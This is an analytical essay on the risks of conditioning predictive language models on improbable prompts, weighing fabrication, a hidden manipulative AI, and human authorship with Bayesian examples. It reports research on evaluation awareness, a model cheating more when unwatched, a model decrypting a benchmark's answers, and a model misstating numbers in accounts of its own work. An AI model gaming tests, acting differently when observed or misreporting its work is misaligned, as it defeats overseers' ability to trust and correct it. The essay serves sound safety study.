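E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). In a reported experiment on extrasensory perception, a Mrs Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Chance alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses, usually within a hundred or so, but she reportedly got 9,410 right. If telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations, anyone who hadn't considered telepathy wildly unlikely beforehand would now have to give it a probability with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

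Jaynes was unconvinced because errors in the records, a hidden mirror, selective reporting or fraud would explain the figures just as well, and each was more plausible to begin with than telepathy. Better figures would not have helped, since they would have made chance a less likely explanation but not deception. The experimenters would first have to push the total probability of deception below that of telepathy to persuade a sceptical reader.

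Suppose the predictor weighs three explanations for the page containing the alignment solution. Each explanation's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it would produce this page. A fabrication, such as a hoax or a short story, has a weight of 1 in 1,000. The hidden AI has a weight of 1 in 10,000, and people honestly solving the problem have a weight of 1 in a million. The user then adds strong evidence that the page is authentic, which reduces the weight of fabrication to 1 in 10 million.

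| Explanation | Weight at first | Share at first | Weight with proof of authenticity | Share with proof of authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 10⁻³ | 91% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% |
| Hidden AI | 10⁻⁴ | 9% | 10⁻⁴ | 99% |
| People | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1% |

Without a proof of authenticity, nine outputs in ten would be worthless, because they would come from hoaxers who have no solution to offer. The proof removes nearly all of these, but it raises the share of outputs written by people by only about one percentage point, and the share written by the AI by ninety. The result is worse unless a text from a manipulative AI is no more harmful than a hoax. Lucassen and Hubinger assume it is more harmful, since in their model a single manipulated output is enough to ruin everything.

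To rule out fiction, Hubinger and colleagues suggest evidence such as technical analyses from other sources, reliable news coverage and cryptographically signed testimonials from alignment researchers. A prankster would have great difficulty supplying all of this, but a powerful AI might not, because it could persuade real researchers to sign. Jermyn saw the same problem with the interview prompt, because if Alice had taken over the world, she could have manipulated the researchers and programs that confirmed her solutions.

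Throughout the example, the AI is a hundred times as likely an explanation as people. Only evidence that people would be more likely to produce than the AI can lower that ratio. If the AI can arrange any observation, no such evidence exists, so the ratio cannot fall. These weights are made up, and if the AI's weight were 1 in 100 million, the same proof of authenticity would leave people with about 90% of the probability. Whether authentication helps therefore depends on which explanation is the most likely after fabrication.

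### A bound for any bad outcome

So far, each calculation has needed a list of possible authors. Another way to limit the risk works even for dangers that nobody has thought of. Let E be the condition, and let "bad" be any outcome the user wants to avoid. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(bad | E) = P(bad and E) / P(E)

Bad outcomes that also satisfy E can't be more probable than bad outcomes in general, so

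P(bad | E) ≤ P(bad) / P(E)

If a condition has a probability of 1 in 100, conditioning on it can make a bad outcome at most 100 times as likely. An outcome that occurs in one unconditioned output in a million will then occur in at most one conditioned output in 10,000. This limit holds whatever causes the bad outcome, so it requires no assumptions about an AI's goals. It is useful only if bad outcomes are rare before conditioning. It also applies to a single output, so the risk across a thousand outputs can be up to a thousand times as high.

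The same limit appears in work on *quantilizers*, a proposed kind of AI that chooses at random among the best few percent of the actions a trusted person might take, instead of always choosing the best. If it draws from the top fraction q, it takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the person would. Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, noted that text models like GPT-3 can be thought of as quantilizers, but that any guarantee is very weak. For these models, q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. Unless the prompt is very short, q is tiny, so 1/q is huge.

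For a text as long as the dull report about drains, the bound is far greater than 1, so it gives no information, even though the report is harmless. The bound is this high because it allows for the worst case, where every bad world produces exactly this text.

The hidden AI is that worst case, because Lucassen and Hubinger assume that it always meets the condition. In the three-way example, the total probability of the page is about 1.1 in 1,000 and the AI's prior is 1 in 10,000, so the bound is 9%, exactly the AI's share of the total. Once the proof of authenticity rules out the fakes, the total falls to about 1 in 10,000 and the bound rises to 99%. The many possible hoaxes had kept the bound low enough to be useful by raising the total probability of the page.

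### Whose probabilities count

Every probability in these formulas is the one the predictor assigns. The user's estimates matter only as guesses at those probabilities, and these guesses can be far off.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a nuclear war, which a user might choose as a condition because it would set back AI development. Suppose the user puts the probability of such a war at 1 in 100, while the model, having learned much more about international politics, puts it at 1 in a million. With the priors in the first table, the user expects the hidden AI to be behind 1% of outputs, but it is actually behind 99% of them. The model's greater knowledge improves its forecasts but also makes this condition more dangerous.

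For predictions about the future, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities beforehand. They expect this to be much harder when the condition describes a different present. The model has no ordinary forecast for a war that, according to its training data, did not happen.

Users can also be wrong about the model's prior for the hidden AI. Lucassen and Hubinger always assume that the real world contains no manipulative AI, because otherwise no plan would work. But the model's prior comes only from its training data, so it may assign a fair chance to such an AI even if none exists, and its predictions will reflect that. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how to test a model's prior safely. They also warn that anyone using a condition near the proposed limit would need extraordinary confidence in their forecasts.

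*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design, a predictor trained on statements that distinguish "someone claimed x" from x itself. In principle, a user could then condition on a theorem being true, rather than on a page that says it is true. This would deal with many fake pages, because a hoaxer can't make a false theorem true by publishing a page about it. The paper sets out requirements for sorting the training data into claims and facts, but not a finished method for doing so.

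Their safety argument still depends on the predictor's probabilities. It compares the predictor with an ideal reasoner that has the same prior and data, and they state plainly that the guarantee is relative to this reasoner's conclusions, not to the truth. If the data contains no hint of a danger, an accurate predictor will miss it. If the data makes a hidden AI look more likely than it is, an accurate predictor will infer one too readily.

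### Would the AI produce this page?

The most doubtful assumption is that the AI would bring about the user's chosen condition with a probability close to 1. In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn wrote that this does a great deal of the work in the argument. If the AI has to guess the condition, and guesses right with probability p, the odds change by a smaller factor:

new odds of the AI = old odds of the AI × p/x

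If p is smaller than x, the condition is evidence against the AI. Hubinger and colleagues make the same allowance in a footnote, saying that the floor falls accordingly. If the AI would produce this page in only 1 case in 1,000, the floor falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 million. As the last column of the first table shows, a condition with a natural probability of 1 in a million then leaves the AI with a probability of about 9% instead of 99%. A condition with a natural probability of 1 in 100 million still leaves it with 91%, so with a lower p the problem still arises, but only for less probable conditions.

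There are good reasons to think p is below 1. The prior of 1 in 10,000 covers only the AI's existence, so p has to cover everything else. The AI must also expect people to use models in this way, care about influencing those people, and choose this kind of page for it. Hubinger and colleagues grant that not every malign AI would care about fooling a model's users.

How much the AI would have to do also matters. Hubinger and colleagues point out that publishing one misleading paper on alignment is easy. Arranging two thousand years of careful research, as in Jermyn's textbook prompt, would take far more work. Lucassen and Hubinger answer that an AI that had already taken over might hardly notice the effort. Their fictional AI has whole galaxies at its disposal and considers a thousand years of staged research a small effort. That is possible, but it is a claim about the AI's aims and resources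 that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. A predictor that considers such an AI likely to have other interests would assign a much lower p.

On the other hand, p may be quite high for the conditions that people most want to use. A full solution to alignment is an obvious thing to ask a powerful predictor for, and people have publicly discussed doing so since 2022. An AI wouldn't have to be very clever to guess that people would do this.

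### Why unlikely weather need not be suspicious

Laplace's second example shows that an improbable announcement can be believable. An urn contains a thousand numbered tickets. Someone draws one, and the same witness, who lies one time in ten, announces number 79. The chance of drawing 79 was 1 in 1,000, the same as the chance of drawing the white ball, but the announcement is 90% likely to be true.

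The two cases differ in what a liar would say. A liar who saw a black ball could only announce a white one, but a liar who saw a ticket has 999 false numbers to choose from and no reason to prefer 79. So "79" is as unlikely from a liar as from an honest witness, and hearing it doesn't change the odds that the witness is telling the truth. Laplace supposed that a witness who had bet heavily on 79 would name it one time in nine when lying, which lowers the probability that the announcement is true from 90% to 7.5%.

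A particular run of weather is like ticket 79. Suppose the prompt lists which of a month's 30 days were wet and which were dry, and that each day was equally likely to be either. The natural probability of that exact list is about 1 in a billion, far below any floor calculated above. But an AI that controlled the weather would have no more reason to choose this list than any other. If it chose at random, p would also be about 1 in a billion, so p/x would be 1 and the probability of such an AI would stay at 1 in 10,000.

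The inference changes if the weather is useful to the user. Rain on election day keeps some voters at home, so a suitable pattern of rain across key districts might elect politicians who favour strict controls on AI. A user could condition on that rain to get a world with fewer dangerous AIs. Each day's weather would be ordinary, but an AI that knew what users wanted would have a reason to arrange the pattern, like the witness with a bet on 79.

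In the comments on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn suggested making the choice of weather pattern unpredictable. If any of a thousand patterns would have the desired political effect, the user could pick one at random, and the AI would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which.

Lucassen replied with a smaller example. Suppose four conditions would each help equally, that each has a natural probability of 1/8, and that no two can happen together. The user picks one at random, so the AI matches it with probability 1/4. The odds of the AI are then multiplied by

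(1/4) / (1/8) = 2

Now suppose the user doesn't pick one, and conditions only on any one of the four happening. This has a natural probability of 1/2, and an AI could arrange it with certainty, so the factor is again 2, and the user gained nothing by choosing at random. The same is true of the thousand weather patterns. If each has a natural probability of 1 in a billion, the chance that one of them occurs is 1 in a million. Choosing one at random multiplies the odds of the AI by (1/1,000) / (1/1,000,000,000), or a million, the same as if the user had asked for any helpful weather.

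So the relevant natural probability is that of any weather with the desired effect. Specifying the exact days of rain makes the prompt less probable but no more suspicious, as long as the AI has no reason to prefer those days. Jermyn accepted the reply. Lucassen was less sure and wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choices, because they might still help in more complicated situations.

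## When does the predictor treat the condition as fiction, a fake or a test?

A *fabrication* is any text that is presented as what the condition describes but isn't, including novels, parodies, hoaxes, bluffs and tests. Fabrication was the most likely explanation for the page about alignment until the user added proof that the page was authentic. It is also the most likely explanation for many of the prompts people have proposed, and the simplest example is a prompt with a future date.

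Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2026 and the prompt begins "AI Alignment Forum, 14 March 2050". The data contains plenty of pages with dates like this, such as short stories, forecasts and April Fools' posts, all written in 2026 or earlier. Judging by this data, a date of 2050 means that someone in the present is pretending, so the accurate continuation is what that person would write, knowing no more about 2050 than the user does.

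Hubinger and colleagues think a model could avoid this conclusion, depending on what it has learned to predict. If it predicts only text collected before a fixed date, it has to treat the 2050 page as a present-day text. If it predicts whatever the same collection process would pick up in any year, the page could be genuine. A model could plausibly learn the broader task, because its training data spans many years without showing exactly when the collecting stopped, and because developers may train it on one year's text and then on the next year's. Still, the researchers' best guess in 2023 was that the models of the time mostly predicted present-day text rather than future text.

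Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, treated text about the future as fiction, but their evidence was thin. The model tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they asked it for text from a future date. They also asked an earlier version of the model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same text with an earlier date and nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year. But its answers followed no sensible pattern. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections when the date was in an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms, and one about snowy weather in New York when the date was in July.

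Past dates are easier for a model to use than future ones. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found small components in several language models that respond to a stated year, such as "In 2004". Disabling them made the models worse at recalling facts tied to a particular time but left their general abilities intact. A model that has read about 2004 can use the date to pick out the right facts, but it would have to extrapolate to 2050. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that language models were up to 16% worse at predicting articles published up to two years after their training data ended. A gap of 24 years would be much harder, even for a model that took the date at face value.

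### Jokes, novels and empty promises

Some titles suit a serious work and a joke equally well. Hubinger and colleagues give the example "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a prompt for extracting real research or an April Fools' post on the forum LessWrong. A predictor has to divide its probability between the two, and the rest of the page may not help much. For instance, a novelist could add the editor's note from the P ≠ NP prompt to make the scene convincing. The note may even be evidence that the page isn't genuine, because real journals seldom need to insist that a theorem is true.

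If the predicted author is a novelist, the continuation will be good fiction. It may describe the excitement in the mathematics department and show a few lines of impressive-looking symbols. But the novelist doesn't have a proof, so an accurate prediction of the novel won't contain one.

Sincere authors can cause the same trouble by claiming more than they have shown. People have posted dozens of papers that claim to settle P versus NP, and none has held up. A predictor trained on them will associate such a title with a mistaken proof, without having to treat the page as a hoax or fiction.

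Hubinger and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote a general essay, starting with the comment that there is unfortunately no single solution and then recommending defining the AI system's goals and developing a framework for its behaviour. The researchers next put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, which suggests that the text comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research group. This time the model wrote an introduction in which it said that the report "presents a full solution" and would offer a set of principles and strategies, but it didn't say what they were.

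The label clearly changed the predicted author's confidence. Hubinger and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether it also produced the model's best attempt at a solution, since a document that only claims to solve alignment can begin the same way as one that does solve it. GPT-3.5 was far too weak to solve the problem, so the label probably changed only what the document claimed.

In an earlier draft they used a future date instead of the ARC label, and that seemed to work too. They withdrew the example after further tests of future dates left them unsure that the effect was real. The remaining pair is also weak evidence, because it consists of only one output for each title, both from a model further trained to follow instructions. The base version was little use for comparison because, at temperature zero, it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text.

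Much stronger models still overclaim, although not necessarily because they are imitating an author who does. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, on exercises in which experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. The model tended to overestimate how novel minor variations on existing work were. A user who asks for original research would face this problem even if the model took the prompt to be genuine.

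### Prompts that look like prompts

The user who types the top of a journal page from 2027 is also making something up. A predictor may infer this, especially if its training data includes other people's prompts. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the most likely explanation of the page is that someone wrote it to get a prediction, the accurate continuation could be more of the prompt. After "Theorem 1. P ≠ NP. Proof." the model might add an instruction to complete the argument in clear steps. Further training doesn't automatically remove the problem, because the user still has to type a question, and the model could continue by making the question longer.

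The problem can arise even if the model predicts only what would appear on the internet. People publish collections of prompts there, so an odd page that breaks off after the word "Proof" may well come from such a collection.

Modern models can recognise artificial questions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the web research test it was taking and decrypted the test's answers.

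Inconsistencies make a staged page easier to spot. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, which a model might explain as a scene from an animated film. Similarly, a journal page might give a volume number that doesn't match the year. If this error appeared on one genuine page in 1,000 and one fake in 10, seeing it would multiply the odds of a fake by 100. GPT-3.5 missed bigger clues when it accepted midterm elections in odd years, but a better predictor would catch more of them.

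The user could have another AI write the page to avoid such slips, but the predictor might then recognise the AI's writing and continue with more of it. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest using the second AI as a judge. The user would condition on the judge reporting that a picture shows a dog, instead of supplying a particular picture of a dog. The predictor could then fill in the picture itself, so the user couldn't get a detail wrong.

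### Models that reject the date and the news

Models can dismiss genuine pages as well as invented ones. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's new model Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he told it that the date was 17 November 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date only after it gained access to live information.

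*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case from the same week, in which a newsletter writer asked the model to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because Google's instructions to the model gave a date in November 2025, which it placed in the future. It also treated GPT-5, an OpenAI model already on sale, as invented. Gemini 3 still did the editing, but it concentrated on flow, clarity and internal consistency, which are sensible priorities for a story but not enough for journalism, where the facts also need to be right.

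Chatbots can also treat surprising real news as fake. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, *WIRED* asked several of them about it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's answer: "That didn't happen." According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, suggested the story came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios", according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Claude and Google's Gemini got the story right. *WIRED* used the free default versions, so the paid ones may have done better.

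These are anecdotes about chatbots, whose further training affects how they treat a user's claims, but they show how readily a model can dismiss a true but surprising page as a fake. Dates are an odd thing for a chatbot to get wrong in this way, since people always use a model after its training data ends and it should therefore expect later dates. Training on old text alone doesn't teach it to expect them, because that text includes no genuine pages from after the data ends. If Gemini 3 didn't accept real articles about 2025, a model is even less likely to accept an invented page from 2050.

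### How often models identify a test

AI companies also have reason to study this problem, because they test new models in invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It matters for conditioning because a predictor might infer that an improbable prompt is a test.

Models seem to recognize tests most often when the scenario is strange. Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was unusual, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic took this as a sign that it needed more realistic scenarios. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings in *Evaluation Awareness*, the clear cases of evaluation awareness in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, came mainly from the most extreme scenarios.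 Bayes' rule would predict this for situations that seldom arise naturally.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic now also examines the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 13% for Sonnet 4.5 isn't comparable because it counted only what the model wrote. cheema mainly objects that the system card reveals little about how, or how much, the model's choices changed.

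All of those transcripts came from tests, so the figures don't measure false alarms. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use, with questions such as whether the exchange served a practical need or measured the model's performance. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

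This was close to a best case, because Li and colleagues searched for the set of up to five questions that worked best for each model on a sample of the transcripts. A model may not make the same judgement when nobody asks. It might also answer dishonestly, which their method can't detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on asking. Using the internal signals of six models, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale for every model.

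In one experiment by Li and colleagues, every model rated real transcripts as more realistic when a Claude model had written the AI's side of the conversation. Writing style accounted for most of the difference, so a model's judgement of whether a page is authentic depends partly on how the page is written. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked about the purpose of transcripts from two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always said the purpose was practical, but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it mostly identified them as tests. A test can contain a realistic piece of work, so both answers are reasonable, and it is hard to tell from them whether GPT-5.4 "thinks" it is in a test.

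Identifying a task as a test can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line at the top saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

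### Why more evidence may not help

The obvious remedy is to make the page more convincing. Besides the analyses, news coverage and signed endorsements mentioned above, Hubinger and colleagues suggested conditioning on seeing the alignment textbook on several days, and on not seeing it posted on 1 April. They expected such evidence to solve the problem of fiction in the long run, particularly if the training text also had reliable dates and sources.

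Extra evidence is only useful if fakes are less likely to have it. Suppose that 90% of genuine textbooks come with an endorsement from a well-known researcher, and that 50% of fake ones do. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the book is genuine by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten independent endorsements would multiply them by

1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

But anyone who can invent one endorsement can invent ten. If half of the fake books and 90% of the genuine ones would include all ten endorsements, and the rest would include none, then all ten together multiply the odds that the book is genuine by only 1.8, the same as one would. Karpathy's articles and images failed in much the same way, because once Gemini 3 had attributed one of them to a faker, the same faker could explain the rest.

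So the evidence has to be something a faker couldn't easily produce. But the user is a faker too, because the textbook doesn't exist and the user invented everything in the prompt that describes it. A novelist or a tester could write the same prompt.

Some evidence is easy to check but very hard to produce. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds, but finding those two factors from 8,633 alone takes longer, and the gap widens enormously as the numbers grow. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody has published those primes. A real page from 2050 might well contain them, and a predictor could confirm them with one multiplication. The user can't supply them, and any made-up factors would show that the page is fake.

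The user could leave such things out, and the predictor would fill in whatever seemed most plausible. But Hubinger and colleagues note that the gaps might themselves be suspicious if everything missing was hard to fake. They also doubt that a user could be confident of having removed every such detail. The signed endorsements they recommend are hard to fake, because anyone can check a digital signature but only the holder of a secret key can make one. The user would have to persuade real researchers to sign statements about a book that doesn't exist. If the predictor had learned that people do this, it would give the signatures less weight.

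Another suggestion is to have a second model screen the prompts and discard any that look artificial. This works only if the second model detects fakes at least as well as the predictor does. Li and colleagues' results suggest that predictors are getting better at this, at least for transcripts of conversations with AI.

Hubinger and colleagues were therefore sceptical about hiding the fact that a prompt is a prompt, but hopeful about ruling out fiction. These views are consistent only if the model can recognise that the user made something up and still treat it as real. They hoped a model would, in effect, recognise that somebody is asking about a page from 2050, then predict what would follow if such a page really turned up in its data. They thought a model could plausibly learn to do this, but were quite uncertain whether training would favour it. Chatbots already work from false premises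 when a user asks them to, but this doesn't show that they would predict how a real page would continue, because novelists work from false premises too. The user needs the real page's continuation, which may look just like one a good novelist would write.

### What the failure costs

A predictor that treats the condition as fiction, a fake or a test usually just produces something useless. A novelist's proof of P ≠ NP would fail Lean's check, and a model that only extends the prompt adds no research. Hubinger and colleagues class these failures as minor challenges that are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. They also expect AI companies to deal with models that merely extend their prompts, because such models couldn't be sold. Predicting text from the present instead of 2050 might even have an advantage, because a real prediction of 2050 could include the work of dangerous AI systems that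 don't exist yet.

The risk to safety comes from a confident fake that somebody believes. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks, the automated graders marked some of its solutions as cheating, but its explanations were so convincing that the graders seemed to have bugs. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The model had described its solutions with numbers that differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. It was lying about its own work rather than continuing a fictional author's, but a reader of a fabricated paper is in a similar position. In this case, peralice could compare the explanation with the code, but a laboratory that acted on a fabricated solution to the alignment problem might discover the mistake only after building the system the solution was supposed to make safe.

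## When does the predictor conclude that an AI wrote the text?

Even a genuine page, one not planted by a hoaxer or tester, can come from an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning a predictor on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for such a game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a program.

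Two quantities decide the matter. The *AI share* is the proportion of texts that AI systems write. The *quality ratio* is how much likelier an AI is than a person to write a text as good as the one on the page. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds of an AI author = AI share / (1 − AI share) × quality ratio

In chess, a very strong game points to an AI almost entirely because of the quality ratio. People still play a huge number of games, but almost none of them are as good as a top program's. Hubinger and colleagues expected both quantities to rise for text. More AI writing on the internet makes any given page more likely to be an AI's, and better AI makes excellent work in particular stronger evidence of an AI author. This is a problem for the method, because a user who wants better-than-human work has to describe the kind of page for which the quality ratio is highest.

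### An article by "an AI writer"

In a small demonstration in the 2023 paper, the researchers gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "The future of AI" at temperature zero, and it wrote a bland essay about lost jobs and malicious uses of the technology. To see how the model would identify the author, they had it complete the sentence "This article was written by". It correctly answered "an AI writer".

Hubinger and colleagues found this very concerning, since it suggested that the model gave most of its probability to an AI author by the end of the essay. But they list several reasons for caution. They got the same text again that day but not later, so the model had apparently changed. The model had also been further trained to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. And when they put the unfinished sentence directly below the title, before the essay, the model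 filled in "Sophia".

The answer may have changed because the essay's style revealed its author, or only because websites tend to disclose AI use in a credit at the end of an article. Even "Sophia" is ambiguous, since it is also the name of a well-known robot. At temperature zero, the likeliest answer can appear when its probability is well below half. The transcript therefore shows that "an AI writer" was a leading answer, but not that it had most of the probability.

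### How much text AI systems write

The evidence about the AI share is much better. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data. They estimate that 24% of the pages in the archive's August 2026 collection contained text that a language model had written or edited. Before 2022, almost no pages did. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, it would reach about 35% by 6 December 2027, the date on the page about P ≠ NP.

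The share depends heavily on the kind of page. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. Commercial .com sites were at 30%, but university and government sites were at only about 6%. The source at the top of a prompt therefore affects the predicted author even before the argument begins. The table combines three of these shares with assumed quality ratios.

| Kind of page | AI share | Chance of an AI author if the quality ratio is 1/10 | If it is 10 | If it is 100 |
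|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sites | 5.8% | 0.6% | 38% | 86% |
| All pages | 24% | 3% | 76% | 97% |
| English-only pages | 32.8% | 5% | 83% | 98% |

A header from a trustworthy institution makes a large difference when the quality ratio is 10, but much less when it is 100. The most ambitious prompts probably have ratios above 100.

Traces of AI are even more common in scientific papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 379 words that became much more frequent after chatbots appeared. They projected each word's 2018–2022 trend forward and compared it with how often the word was actually used. For example, the earlier trend predicted that 33% of abstracts from December 2025 would contain "these", but 50% did. From sets of such words, they estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs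 of AI assistance by the end of 2025.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate the share at 54% for 2025. The estimate depends on how often astronomers would use the telltale words today if chatbots didn't exist, which nobody can observe. Other assumptions about this raised the estimate to as much as 80%, and it was at least 36% in all their checks.

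The chances in the table are too high if the question is who did the thinking, because they also count papers and web pages that a person wrote and an AI edited. Only 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers disclosed using a language model, and nearly all the disclosures that Saad and Ting found were about grammar, clarity or other language editing. An astronomer who used a chatbot to correct their English still chose the question and took the measurements. Holzwarth and colleagues likewise found signs of AI in 68% of short passages from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. A predictor continuing a paper with signs of AI should therefore mostly expect a person's ideas in a chatbot's prose.

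### Research goes the way of chess

The quality ratio for original mathematics was still low in spring 2026. That May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to the standard of a top journal.

The ratio rose very quickly after that. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on subjects including sphere packing, group theory and quantum games. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of these problems, wrote of "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026). In September, as Scientific American reported, another OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations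 for fluid motion can "blow up", with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some points, and Lean certified the proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and two independently written proof checkers found no errors.

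*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. An expert and an AI therefore wrote the claimed Riemann Hypothesis proof together. But there is no comparable list of famous problems that people solved without AI in the same months.

Torres also reports that on the day Alpöge released the Lean code, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Accounts of these two proofs give a predictor good reason to associate a long human-written proof with mistakes and a machine-checked one with AI.

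This changes how a predictor should read the prompt about P ≠ NP. Its editor's note says that Lean accepted the proof. That detail is meant to show that the proof is right, and after November 2026 it is evidence that an AI wrote it. The fact that four specialists supposedly read the proof is some evidence for a human author, since Alpöge released no readable version and reported that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But this evidence is weak, because people can follow some AI proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

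For a document that can appear only once, such as the first proof of P ≠ NP, the AI share and the quality ratio reduce to a simpler comparison of how likely each kind of author is to have produced it by the stated date. Suppose the predictor gives AI systems a 1 in 10 chance of publishing a proof by December 2027, and people working without AI a 1 in 1,000 chance. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of an AI author.

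The predictor's conclusion depends heavily on when its training data ends. Data up to April 2026 contained forecasts of AI mathematicians but no AI proof of this standard, while data up to the end of November contained several such proofs. The same prompt could therefore lead one version of a model to predict a human author and the next version to predict an AI.

### Recognizing machine-written text

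A predictor can also judge by style, and there is evidence that a language model's next-token probabilities already carry some information about whether a machine wrote a text. Both of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues applied to their pages are built from language models. One is a small model from Meta, further trained on texts labeled by how much an AI had contributed to them. The other, Binoculars, was not trained to tell authors apart. It compares how predictable a text is to two ordinary language models, and machine-written text tends to be more predictable.

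The information is patchy, though. In one benchmark, Binoculars caught only 15% of the non-English AI text, so the researchers used it only on pages with English. They also found that detectors miss some entirely AI-generated texts and flag some mostly human-written ones. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote their paper.

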